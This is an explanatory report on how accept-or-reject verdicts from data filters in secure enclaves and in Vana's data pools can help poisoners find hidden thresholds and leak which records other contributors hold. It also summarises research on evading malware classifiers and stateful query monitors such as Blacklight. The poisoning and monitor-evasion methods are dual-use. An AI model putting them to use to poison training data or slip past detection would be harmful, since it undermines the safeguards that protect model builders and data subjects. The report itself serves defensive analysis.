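# Accept-or-Reject Verdicts on Hidden Training Data: Help for Poisoners and Leaks About Other Contributors

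## How a hidden data check works and what its verdict reveals

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples, and in some fields no single organisation has enough of them. Hospitals, banks and companies under cyberattack each hold records that would help the others, but law or commercial caution keeps them from sharing those records. Sealed hardware lets them train a model together without anyone seeing the records. Each party (a contributor) sends encrypted data to a protected region of a computer, where a program checks the data and trains a model on whatever passes. The contributor then learns whether the check accepted its data. This verdict is often a single word, but the program computes it from secrets, so a contributor who collects enough verdicts can learn how to shape harmful data to pass the check, or what data other contributors have submitted.

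### Pooling records in an enclave

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes four hospitals, A to D, that want to train a diagnostic model on the health records of all their patients. Together the records cover a broader population than any one hospital sees, but the US health-privacy law HIPAA tightly restricts sharing them. The hospitals could use federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a coordinator. This requires a lot of communication, tends to produce a less accurate model, and doesn't guarantee that each participant trained on honest data. According to Allen and colleagues, organisations in practice put their records in access-controlled commercial clouds, sign data-use agreements and trust the cloud provider.

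They propose training inside an enclave instead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines an enclave, or trusted execution environment, as a region of computation that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. A contributor can also use a procedure called remote attestation to check which program is running inside. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the enclave's initial code and configuration, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The report also contains a fresh challenge from the contributor, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

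Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) built a prototype in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, and the four hospitals could follow the same steps. Hospital A encrypts its records on its own machines with its own key and uploads them. It then requests an attestation report and compares the hash in it with the hash of the program all four hospitals have reviewed. Only if the hashes match, it opens a secure channel into the enclave and sends the key. The enclave checks a cryptographic tag on each batch, discards any batch that was altered in transit or came from an unregistered sender, decrypts the rest and trains on it. (The prototype assumed attestation had already happened, because of an Intel licensing restriction.) Enclaves at the time had 128 megabytes of protected memory and no graphics processors, so Gu's team kept only the first layers of the neural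 network inside. In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues describe newer Nvidia chips that extend the protection to graphics processors. They measured a five percent loss of throughput when they added enclaves and data-integrity checks to a simple federated training task.

The tag on a batch shows who sent it and that nobody changed it in transit, but not whether the records are true. A registered hospital with a corrupt employee or a compromised server can send poison, meaning training data made to damage the model or to plant a chosen behaviour in it, and the tag will still be valid. In an ordinary project, an engineer might inspect the files. Here the operator has no key, the other hospitals have no right to look, and the contributor is the suspect. Gu and colleagues call the conflict between confidentiality and accountability a paradox of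 collaborative training, because the secrecy that protects honest contributors also protects a poisoner. Their remedy stores a fingerprint of every training example with its contributor's identity, and uses the fingerprints to trace bad predictions to their source after the fact. Guo and colleagues make each participant commit to a hash of its dataset before training, which prevents it from swapping the data midway, but they acknowledge that it can still commit to bad data.

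To stop poison before training, the hospitals need a program inside the enclave that reads the records for them. This program, called a filter, decides whether a submission enters the pool, which is the data already accepted from all contributors. *Glimmers* (Lie and Maniatis, 2017) proposed an early relative of the filter, an enclave on the user's own device that validates data for a shared service such as a predictive keyboard. Its simplest check requires each word weight to lie between 0 and 1, so it rejects a weight of 538 but accepts an invented weight of 0.9. The result can be "valid" or "invalid", or a confidence value. *Glimmers* also notes that the result could leak information, and suggests that the enclave sign a failed contribution anyway, with a mark of invalidity that only the service can read. The contributor then learns nothing, which is safe but doesn't help an honest hospital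 whose upload failed because of a wrong date format.

### What a verdict depends on

In the hospital design of Allen and colleagues the trained model is the only thing that leaves the enclave. Once the filter reports back, verdicts leave it too. One can write a verdict as

V(x; D, θ)

where x is the submission, D is the pool and θ (theta) stands for the filter's settings: its thresholds, its rules, the weights of any scoring formula. The contributor chooses x and sees V. The other two inputs are hidden, and each gives rise to its own leak.

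If D and θ stay fixed while the contributor varies x, the changes in V show the boundary between what passes and what fails, and so reveal θ. This leak helps a poisoner. In computer security terms, the filter has become an oracle, a system whose outputs an attacker can collect for inputs of their choosing. The other leak occurs whenever D affects V. A contributor can then choose an x whose verdict depends on some fact about the pool, and the verdict reveals that fact, even if the contributor has no interest in poisoning.

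A self-contained check depends only on the submission and on public rules, so its verdict tells the contributor nothing they couldn't have computed themselves. A pool-dependent check can return different verdicts on the same x when other parties' data differ, so V(x; D, θ) ≠ V(x; D′, θ) for some pools D and D′. A check with secret settings that the hospitals chose by hand, without using the pool, falls between the two. Its verdicts can help a poisoner discover the settings, but they reveal nothing about any patient.

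| Check on a batch of records | Verdict depends on | What a contributor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure lies in a published range | x and public rules | Nothing new |
| Anomaly score is below a secret threshold set by hand | x and θ | The threshold |
| No record duplicates one already accepted | x and D | Whether a given record is in the pool |
| Average age is close to the pool's average | x and D | The pool's average, and how it shifts when others upload |
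| The model improves when trained on the batch as well | x, D and θ | How the batch compares with what others supplied |

A check's settings can also depend on the pool. If the enclave fits the anomaly threshold to the records it has accepted so far, θ is a function of D, so a check that looks like the one in the second row of the table is actually pool-dependent.

Publishing the settings removes the need to keep them secret, but it does not prevent poisoning. A poisoner who knows the full rules can test data privately as often as needed and submit once. Hiding θ helps the hospitals only until the verdicts reveal it, which can happen quickly.

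### Finding a hidden threshold in ten answers

Suppose the filter gives each batch an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and accepts the batch if the score is no higher than a secret threshold t. An attacker at hospital D can produce batches with any score and wants to find t. The attacker first submits a batch that scores 0.5. If the enclave accepts it, t is at least 0.5; if the enclave rejects it, t is lower. Either verdict rules out half the range, and the attacker next tries the middle of what remains.

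If t = 0.637, the enclave accepts 0.5, rejects 0.75, accepts 0.625 and rejects 0.6875, which confines t to an interval 1/16 wide. Six more answers confine it to between 0.6367 and 0.6377. Each answer halves the interval, so n answers leave a width of 1/2ⁿ, and ten leave 1/1024. No strategy can guarantee a narrower interval with ten answers, because ten accept-or-reject answers can form only 1,024 different patterns.

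The attacker does not need to know the scoring formula. If the score rises with the share of poisoned records, the attacker can mix clean and poisoned records and run the same search on that share. After ten verdicts, the attacker can find the largest share that passes to within a tenth of a percentage point, provided the filter allows ten submissions and its threshold stays fixed.

A numeric score gives an attacker far more information per answer than an accept-or-reject verdict. A score reported to three decimal places can take about a thousand values, so one score can carry as much information as ten verdicts. If the reply is the margin by which the batch passed or failed, a single submission with a known score reveals the threshold t. The attacker can also see from the scores whether a small change helped, even while the batch is still failing, and so knows which way to move. If the formula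 adds up 20 measurements with secret weights and a constant, 21 suitably chosen submissions are enough to solve for all 21 unknowns. With verdicts alone, the attacker would have to search along each of the 20 directions separately, using around ten answers for each.

Similar extraction is possible against commercial models. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that $8,000 of queries would be enough to steal the weights of one layer of gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model.

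### A rejected duplicate

Filters commonly remove duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorise a record that appears several times in its training data. Suppose the pool holds records from cancer clinics, and the filter rejects any record that matches an accepted one on name and date of birth. Someone at hospital D wants to know whether a neighbour is a cancer patient, so they submit a plausible record with the neighbour's name and date of birth. If the filter rejects it as a duplicate, the neighbour is in the pool.

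If the enclave rejects a neighbour's record without giving a reason, the attacker submits the same record under an invented name. If that version passes, the only explanation for the first rejection is that the neighbour matched someone already in the pool. The attacker can't usefully repeat the test once the neighbour's record passes, because the record joins the pool and a second submission would only detect the attacker's own copy.

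Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues identified the underlying mechanism in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). With a filter, whether one person's data is kept depends on another person's data. They had to infer a deletion from the trained model's behaviour, which an explicit verdict makes unnecessary.

None of this involves breaking the enclave, which keeps outsiders from reading or altering the computation while it runs but releases whatever the approved program outputs. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) explains that even perfect security of that kind does not stop a recipient from inferring facts about individuals from the output alone.

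### Measuring the leak

The duplicate trick is a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record is in a private dataset. Researchers usually study membership inference as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the dataset or a fresh one. The attacker, who can query the system, guesses which it was.

Average accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct, is a poor measure of the harm. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, which seriously harms the people it identifies. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, which makes it practically useless. The paper therefore recommends measuring the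 true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly naming no more than, say, 0.1% of non-members. A simple attack tested on an image classifier had 60% average accuracy but a true-positive rate of zero at that setting. Carlini and colleagues argue that for medical data, reliably identifying even a few people is already a violation. By this measure, the duplicate check is about as bad for privacy as a check can be, because exact matching and the control submission let the attacker identify every member they ask about with no false positives.

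Differential privacy is the standard way to put a ceiling on such attacks. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each person that taking part in a dataset will make almost no difference to what comes out. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two pools that differ by one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

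Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε (epsilon) is 0, the record has no influence on the output, and the output is useless as a description of the pool. At ε = 0.1, the record's presence can raise the probability of any output by about 11%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. A looser version adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025), a set of Harvard University lecture slides, states that the true-positive rate of a membership inference attack can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. At ε = 1, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can therefore identify at most 0.27% of the members.

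A deterministic check whose verdict depends on the pool cannot meet this definition. If it accepts x with one pool and rejects x with another, then adding or removing records one at a time to turn the first pool into the second must flip the verdict at some step. At that step, a single record changes the probability of acceptance from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows.

The amount of noise the filter needs depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the number the filter computes. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of the average age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100, which one person can shift by at most 0.01 years. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale equal to sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 0.02, and the published average lies within about 0.06 years of the truth 95% of the time.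 Noise this small would barely affect a filter that compares ages with the pool's average.

A duplicate check fares much worse, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one record is present. If the check's yes-or-no answer satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5 and has equal false-positive and false-negative rates, it must be wrong at least 38% of the time.

The guarantee also covers one record, and it weakens to kε for a group of k records. It can hide a patient who appears once, but it does little to hide a patient with forty entries or the fact that hospital A contributed at all.

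Repeated questions weaken the protection in a similar way. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* explains that, in the simplest case, someone can ask the same question many times and average the noisy replies to cancel the noise. Answers to different questions can also be combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment and notices that the count rose on the day a new colleague started. Neither count is sensitive alone, but together they suggest that the new colleague is receiving treatment. A contributor who obtains a pool-dependent score before and after another hospital's upload can make the same kind of comparison.

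Under basic composition, the ε values of successive answers add up. When the noise in each answer is independent, the probabilities multiply, and e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). The sum holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, as in the threshold search. Ten verdicts at ε = 0.5 therefore total ε = 5, which raises the ceiling on the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 0.16% for one verdict to almost 15%. Steinke shows that this sum cannot be improved in general, although the version with δ permits a smaller total.

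The hospitals can instead fix a privacy budget, a total ε for all answers about the pool, and divide it among them. Dividing a budget of 1 equally among ten verdicts gives each an ε of 0.1, which requires ten times the noise of a single verdict using the whole budget. If the hospitals also want the trained model to be differentially private, training uses part of the same budget. Harvard University's slides describe a program that subtracts each answer's ε from the remaining budget and refuses to answer once too little is left. An enclave keeps the remaining budget in its saved state, so the budget protects patients only if the machine's operator cannot restart the enclave from an older copy.

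## Vana: encrypted contributions scored in an enclave

Vana runs a public system with much the same parts as the hospital design, but its contributors are individuals who submit records such as exported ChatGPT conversations. The system uses a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Groups called DataDAOs use the ledger to pool their members' files. According to Vana's *What are DataDAOs?*, contributors earn a pool's tokens for data that pass its filter, and AI developers must destroy some of those tokens to use the pool. Each DataDAO writes its own filter, and the filter's results are public. There is no known report of an attack on these scores, and the risks described below are inferred from Vana's documentation.

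### From upload to public proof

The contributor first signs a fixed message with their blockchain wallet, and the signature serves as an encryption key that only they can reproduce. According to Vana's *Data Storage*, they then encrypt the file, upload it to a service such as Dropbox or Google Drive, and write its address to a public registry, which returns an identifying number.

Vana's *Data Validation*, in its September 2025 version, describes the next steps. The contributor's app looks up the current fee and pays it into a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract holds the money and assigns the job to one of a network of enclave machines. The app sends that machine the decryption key and the address of the pool's validation program. The machine decrypts the file and runs the program on it inside an enclave built on Intel's TDX. It then signs the result and uploads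 it to IPFS, a public file-sharing network. The contract checks this signed proof, adds it to the file's entry in the registry and releases the fee to the machine's operator.

The contributor's app supplies the program's address, so a dishonest contributor could name a more lenient program. volaradlp's *Data Liquidity Pool (DLP)*, one pool's copy of Vana's template contracts, guards against this by paying only for proofs from the program whose address the pool has registered.

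### What the proof contains

The result has six fields. "Valid" is a yes or no, and the overall score, authenticity, ownership, quality and uniqueness are numbers from 0 to 1. The sample response in *Data Validation* shows a valid file with an overall score of 0.85 and 1.0 for each of the other four scores.

Vana's *Data Attestation* gives a more informative sample for a file that failed. Its overall score is 0.841, with 1 for ownership, 0.735 for quality and 0 for both authenticity and uniqueness. The pool also published the file's total, 0.5, and the pass mark, 0.68. Dividing 0.5 by 0.68 gives the quality score of 0.735, so quality in this sample seems to be the fraction of the pass mark that the file achieved, which tells the contributor how far it fell short. Such a margin would expose the threshold if it were hidden, but this pool publishes it.

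The overall score can be worked out in the same way. A builder's tutorial, Vana's *3. Create Proof-of-Contribution Job*, has another sample in which authenticity and uniqueness are again 0, while ownership, quality and the overall score are all 1. If the overall score is a weighted sum and both samples use the same weights, then

w(ownership) + w(quality) = 1

w(ownership) + 0.735 · w(quality) = 0.841

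and the weights come out at 0.4 for ownership and 0.6 for quality. (The valid file with 0.85 doesn't fit, so it either comes from a pool with another formula or is a made-up illustration.) Nothing secret is lost here, because each pool has to publish its validation program. But a pool that tried to hide its formula while publishing the component scores could lose it to an onlooker who had never paid for a verdict.

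### Comparing a file with everyone else's

Vana's *Proof of Contribution* works through the checks for a pool of ChatGPT conversations. The contributor supplies their ChatGPT export file and the download link OpenAI emailed them. The validation program downloads the original through the link and compares the two files' checksums (hashes of their contents). A match establishes that the file is authentic, and having the link is the evidence that the contributor owns it. To assess quality, another language model rates a sample of the conversations on criteria such as coherence and relevance. The program can run all these checks without reading any other contributor's file.

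Uniqueness is different. Vana suggests turning the conversations into a feature vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar text, and comparing it with a store of vectors from all earlier submissions. Each pool chooses its own formula, but a simple one would be

u(x) = 1 − max sim(f(x), f(xᵢ))

where f(x) is the new file's vector, the xᵢ are the earlier files, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1. If the closest earlier file has a similarity of 0.97, the new one scores 0.03. This catches a copy with a few words changed, which an exact match on name and date of birth would miss. Audata's *Proof of Contribution* describes the same idea in a pool of voice recordings that uses Vana's validators: the program computes an audio fingerprint and compares it with existing entries.

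A contributor can learn from a graded uniqueness score how close their file is to the nearest earlier one, but not whose file that is. If the store holds all earlier submissions, it includes files the filter rejected, so someone with no data in the pool could still affect the next person's score.

| Field | Kind of check | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Pool-dependent if the pass rule uses uniqueness or another comparison with the pool; otherwise self-contained | Anyone, in the public proof |
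| Overall score | Pool-dependent if any component is | Anyone, on the blockchain itself |
| Authenticity | Self-contained, apart from a query to the original source | Anyone, in the public proof |
| Ownership | Self-contained, apart from a check on the contributor's wallet or account | Anyone, in the public proof |
| Quality | Self-contained if the model that rates the file is fixed and public | Anyone, in the public proof |
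| Uniqueness | Pool-dependent | Anyone, in the public proof |

These classifications are based on the ChatGPT example, and another pool could build its checks differently. Vana's December 2024 whitepaper suggests that a health-data pool might check how fresh the data are, how often the patient took measurements and how accurate the device was. All of those checks can be self-contained. By contrast, Vana's *Proof of contribution*, a July 2026 successor to the guide with the ChatGPT example, recommends a model influence function, which measures how much new information a file adds to a model. If that model was trained on the pool's data, the score depends on what everyone else has supplied and so leaks information about it. Researchers have measured this kind of leak in other payment schemes.

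Influence scores also cannot by themselves distinguish valuable examples from poisoned ones. Vana's *Model Influence Functions* notes that the most influential examples are often ambiguous, such as a handwritten 2 that could pass for a 7, because they force the model to refine its boundaries. A 7 that someone has deliberately labelled as a 2 would also change the model a lot, so it would get a high score too.

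### What the public fields could give away

Everyone can see the verdict here, whereas in the hospital example only the contributor sees it. Vana's *Data Registry* says that users can look up any file by its number and retrieve its proofs. Vana's *Validators* (July 2026) says that raw data is protected and that only proofs and metadata reach the machine's operator and the blockchain. That is true of the text of a conversation, but the metadata includes a uniqueness score, which the program computes from other people's text.

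Suppose a contributor has the same file scored twice, a month apart, and its uniqueness score drops. If the program leaves the contributor's own first copy out of the comparison, the drop means someone submitted something similar in between. Each proof carries a creation time and the owner's wallet address, so the contributor can also use the public record to narrow down who it might have been. A wallet address is a pseudonym, but people often link theirs to their name by using it elsewhere.

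The authenticity check makes it harder to use the uniqueness score against a chosen person. An attacker who invents an export resembling that person's conversations has no OpenAI link to go with it, so the file fails. This protects the person only if the program then withholds the uniqueness score. Vana's sample of a failed file has a value in every field, and a pool that did the same would reveal the score to the attacker while rejecting the file. It could avoid this by checking authenticity first and leaving uniqueness out of the proof whenever that check fails. A pool of survey answers can't rely on the same defence. Vana points out that such answers have no original to compare with, and that uniqueness matters even more for them.

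The public proof includes a checksum of the decrypted file, which can reveal membership without any scoring. Anyone who already holds an exact copy, such as the service that produced the export, can compute the checksum, search for it in the public proofs and find the wallet that submitted the file. The test fails if even one byte differs, so it doesn't help a stranger who is guessing at the contents of a long chat history. It would be more worrying for short, standardised records that an outsider could reconstruct exactly.

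The public validation program is more useful to a poisoner than the public scores. Vana's tutorial shows builders how to run their validation program on their own computer, and because the program is public, a contributor can also run it before submitting anything. The contributor can't run checks that need the pool's data or a secret that the program receives only inside the enclave, such as the access key for an outside service.

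An authentic file can still be harmful, because a user can type anything into ChatGPT and the export will be genuine. The quality check covers only a sample of the conversations. If it samples 10 out of 500, and five of the 500 contain planted text, it will miss all five about 90% of the time.

### What 0.01 VANA buys

*Data Validation* gives 0.01 VANA (the network's own currency) as an example fee for one job and says that the fee changes with load. The fee pays the operators of the enclave machines. Vana doesn't present it as a security measure, but at a fee of c, n verdicts still cost n · c, whether the file passes or fails.

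The fee deters a broad search for members much more than a search for a threshold. The threshold search in the previous section took ten answers, which would cost 0.1 VANA, and each further halving of the uncertainty would add only 0.01. Finding out whether particular people's records are in a pool takes at least one submission per person, so checking a thousand people would cost at least 10 VANA. In September 2024, when the network was still in testing, an earlier version of Vana's *Data Validation* gave 3 VANA as its example fee. At that price, the threshold search would cost 30 VANA and checking a thousand people would cost at least 3,000.

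Rewards can offset the fee. In the template contracts, a contributor receives the file's score multiplied by a factor that the pool sets. With a factor of 2, the documented example, a file that scores 0.85 earns 1.7 of the pool's tokens. If those are worth more than the fee, the contributor profits from every accepted submission and loses money only on rejected ones. The contract pays only once per file number, but a contributor could submit the same data again under a new number. A pool that dropped its uniqueness check to protect privacy could therefore end up paying for the same file repeatedly.

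The template allows a pool to carry out blockchain transactions on a contributor's behalf, to spare them the transaction costs. If the pool also pays the validation fee, it can accidentally let a curious contributor probe for information about other members for free.

A fee works even when the pool doesn't know who is submitting. An attacker who splits a hundred submissions among fifty wallets pays the same as one who sends them all from a single wallet. Audata instead bans a user after more than ten recordings fail verification. An attacker could finish the threshold search before the ban, even after ten rejections in a row, and a banned user might return with a new wallet. Vana says that proof of contribution prevents people from using fake identities to manipulate a dataset. The ChatGPT check partly supports that claim because each file needs a real account behind it, but the claim is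 weaker for a pool like Audata, which doesn't verify ownership.

The 0.01 figure is no longer current. By April 2026 Vana had withdrawn the pages it came from. The July 2026 *Proof of contribution* still has contributors paying "a small fee" for each job, but it gives no amount, no rule on resubmitting a file and no limit on the number of jobs. In November 2026 Vana's fee page covered what developers pay to read a user's data and listed no validation fee. As of the same month, Vana's *Confidential compute* lists enclave execution as in place and jobs that run over many users' pooled data as still planned.

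### Why publish the scores

The scores determine who gets paid. The template contract multiplies the score by the pool's factor and issues tokens accordingly, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check that a contributor received the right amount. Other token holders have reason to check, because an inflated score creates tokens that dilute theirs, and tokens carry votes on how the pool operates. If the scores were secret, members would have to trust whoever ran the pool. Vana's *Data Validators* gives "transparency and trust" as the purpose of recording proofs publicly.

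Contributors also want to know why they received what they did. The person behind the failed sample can see that ownership was fine and that the total of 0.5 fell short of the required 0.68, which is far more useful than a bare rejection. These details also help buyers, who can't open an encrypted file before paying for it. In *Data Attestation*, Vana gives the example of a pool that publishes the number of conversations in each export so that anyone can judge the export's value.

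Not all of these needs require every field to be public. A contributor could receive the detailed scores privately, and the contract needs only the overall score to calculate the payment. In August 2026 Vana described a planned record of where data came from that would publish much less. The blockchain would hold only hashes, and authorised buyers would fetch the details and check them against the hash. A file's owner could also prove that it contains some minimum number of conversations without disclosing its contents. The record was not yet live. Vana describes it as a way to show buyers where data came from, so it would not by itself let contributors check one another's payments.

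## A malware detector that answers only accept or reject

A pool could reveal less than Vana's do by returning only "accept" or "reject", without scores. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested how much protection that gives, using malware detectors rather than data filters. The attacker in the paper wants to email a victim a PDF that carries malware. The mail provider scans attachments with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's design, training data or internal score, but can send versions of the file to their own account and see which ones arrive. The provider may blacklist the attacker after too many tries, so the attacker wants to succeed with as few queries (submissions that get an answer) as possible.

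### A sense of progress from one-bit answers

The attacker uses three components without needing to know how they work inside. The detector accepts or rejects a file. The modifier makes a random change, such as inserting, deleting or replacing an object in the PDF. The tester opens the file in an isolated virtual machine and checks whether the malware still runs, because a random change can break the malware instead of disguising it. The detector belongs to someone else. The attacker can use the modifier and tester freely, although each run of the tester took about 45 seconds.

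A rejection doesn't show whether the file nearly passed, so Dang and colleagues estimate how close it came by counting changes. The modifier applies random changes to a rejected file, one after another, until the malware has stopped working and the detector accepts the file. Let m be the number of changes after which the malware stops working, and r the number after which the detector accepts the file. If r is smaller than m, some version passes the detector and still works, so the attacker has succeeded. If r is larger, the difference measures how far the attacker is from succeeding. For one file in the study, m was 42 and r was 60, so the malware stopped working 18 changes before the detector accepted the file.

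Random changes rarely repair broken malware or bring back a suspicious feature, so the attacker can find r with the same halving search that found the hidden threshold in the hospital example. This takes six or seven queries for a sequence of 50 to 80 changes.

The full attack tries 20 random sequences in each round and keeps the five with the best value of m − r. It follows each of those three-quarters of the way to the point where the malware breaks, and starts the next round from there. It saves queries by identifying the best five without measuring r exactly for all 20.

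### 500 files against two detectors

The study used two published detectors, altered to return only accept or reject. PDFRATE takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees. Hidost looks at how the objects in a PDF are nested and draws a boundary between malicious and harmless structures. For each detector, the attack found a working disguise for all 500 malicious files. Against PDFRATE, most files needed at most 494 queries, and the hardest needed up to 786. Against Hidost, even the easiest took 427. An unguided search, which tests random changes until one works, took an average of 6.7 hours per file against Hidost, compared with five minutes for the guided search.

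The threshold search in the hospital example needed only ten answers because the attacker already knew to vary the share of poisoned records. Here the attacker needs hundreds of queries because they also have to discover which changes matter.

Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and capped each search at 2,500 queries. PDFRATE normally rejects a file when half its trees vote against the file. With the threshold lowered to 45%, the attack still succeeded every time, but its success rate fell to 68% at a threshold of 40% and to 35% at a threshold of 35%. Against a stricter Hidost, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. PDFRATE's developers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 20% and 80% barely affects accuracy on ordinary files, so this defence may sacrifice little accuracy. A data filter could use the same defence only if honest batches also score far from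 the threshold.

In the same test, an older attack that uses the detector's numerical score did worse, with 26% against the strictest PDFRATE and 50% against the stricter Hidost. Dang's team suggest that the one-bit attack gains from also using the tester's results. Publishing scores is still no safer than publishing verdicts alone, because an attacker who receives both can ignore the score and run the one-bit search.

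### Poison is harder to test than malware

Nothing in the search is specific to PDFs, and a corrupt contributor already has two of the three components, since the filter is the detector and any program that edits records can serve as the modifier. The tester is harder to supply because whether poison works depends on the trained model, which the attacker usually sees only after the pool has closed. The attacker can measure r, the number of changes after which the filter accepts a batch, but has to guess m, the number after which the poison no longer has any effect. A batch may therefore pass the filter because the changes have made it harmless.

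An attacker at hospital D can train a stand-in model on their own records and test the poison on it. The results are a less accurate guide to the poison's effect the more the pool differs from those records, and the attacker can't see how many clean examples from the other hospitals will dilute the poison. Poison that reverses a diagnosis needs less testing, because the diagnosis stays reversed however much the attacker disguises the rest of the record, but the damage still depends on the pool.

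An accepted email lands in the attacker's own inbox and affects nobody, whereas an accepted batch joins the pool, where investigators may later find it. If a check depends on the pool, the batch can also change that check, so that the next verdict comes from a different rule. The two PDF detectors, by contrast, stayed fixed throughout and always gave the same answer to the same file.

The number of queries matters more for some pools than for others. A hospital that uploads one batch a month would need 41 years to collect 494 verdicts. At Vana's old example fee of 0.01 VANA per verdict, a contributor could collect them for about 5 VANA, as fast as the machines could run.

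### A memory of earlier queries

Dang and colleagues pointed out that their own attack usually takes hundreds of queries with similar files, so a detector that stored earlier files could recognise the search. Researchers have developed this defence mostly for image classifiers, where an attacker must submit many nearly identical images to find a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model give the wrong label.

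The best-known defence of this kind is Blacklight, from 2022. It rounds pixel brightness coarsely so that tiny changes disappear, then hashes many short runs of pixels. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects a new image if about half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier one. Blacklight keeps one history for all users, because attackers can easily get around per-account histories by opening more accounts (Sybil identities). In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) beat an older per-account defence using 2 to 21 accounts.

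Blacklight looked strong at first, and its developers reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. Its memory needs emptying about once a day, but they estimated that an attacker who paused until each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack. Feng and colleagues reproduced the 0% result for standard attacks.

They then used the rejections to get past Blacklight. A rejection tells the attacker that an image was too similar to an earlier one, which makes the defence's memory an oracle for the similarity rule. Their method, OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), first runs a binary search for the smallest random change that usually gets through. The attacker makes the changes larger if the defence rejects too many of the changed images, and smaller otherwise. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with changes of that size and replaces any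 query that the defence still rejects with a fresh random one.

The attacks' success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. For every dataset and each of the four defences in the study, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Some attacks gained less. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, one of the six reached only 38% against Blacklight. One attack on small images needed about 1,500 queries, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. At the prices of commercial image services, the added cost ranged from less than a dollar to about $18.

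Making Blacklight stricter didn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised its similarity setting from 0.5 to 0.7, it wrongly rejected 0.9% of ordinary images instead of 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why. Let H(x) be the fingerprint of an image x, and suppose the defence reports a match when two fingerprints are no further apart than a distance τ (tau). Then

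share of attack queries caught = Pr[‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ]

share of honest queries rejected = Pr[‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ]

where δ is the attacker's random change and x₁ and x₂ are unrelated images. The same τ appears in both lines, so raising it to catch more attacks also rejects more honest users. The attacker controls δ, and larger changes lower the first probability without affecting the second. Hooda and colleagues confirmed the pattern for Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA, on two large image collections. The attacker can't enlarge δ forever, because answers about very different images say little about the original one, but OARS shows that there is usually enough room.

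### Records that are not images

Unlike photographs, medical records and software can have features that an attacker can't change slightly. For example, a program either calls a certain system function or it doesn't. Rashid and Such (2023) explain in *MalProtect* that attackers therefore disguise malware by transplanting features from harmless programs. They found that defences based on similarity alone are much less effective against this. OARS had already exposed the same weakness in a similarity-based malware defence for industrial devices, where three of the six attacks reached a 100% success rate.

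MalProtect combines several signals, including the distance between recent queries, the number of features they share, and a neural network's estimate of how unusual a query is. Each signal produces a score between 0 and 1, and another model predicts from these scores whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect cut successful evasion by more than 80% for Android and Windows malware, and that even an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence could not evade it to any significant degree. A table of diagnoses and prescriptions is more like malware feature data than a photograph, so MalProtect is probably the better template for a hospital filter. Like Blacklight, it keeps one query history for all users.

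### Judging the whole sequence

OARS keeps each query just far enough from the others, but the queries still belong to one search. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that detects the pattern of that search. It links each new image to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than ordinary images usually are. Honest queries mostly stay unconnected or form small, loose groups. An attack's queries grow into a tree, because the attacker tries many variations around one image, moves to a better one and varies that. The defence adds up the similarities along each group's links and passes groups with unusually high totals to a neural network trained to recognise the shapes attacks make.

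Across four image collections and six attacks, OARS succeeded against the new defence 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The new defence also raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly rejected 0.23% of frames from face videos, which look very similar even when there is no attack, while Blacklight rejected 31.68%.

Two attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, still succeeded more often than the average, at 20% and 18%. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, which is too few to show much of a sequence. Their defence examines only groups of more than 15 queries and needs about 20 to detect an ordinary attack. A contributor searching for a single hidden threshold would need only ten. OARS also predates this defence and targets pairwise comparisons, so the 4.08% is weaker evidence about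 an attacker who tries to disguise the tree.

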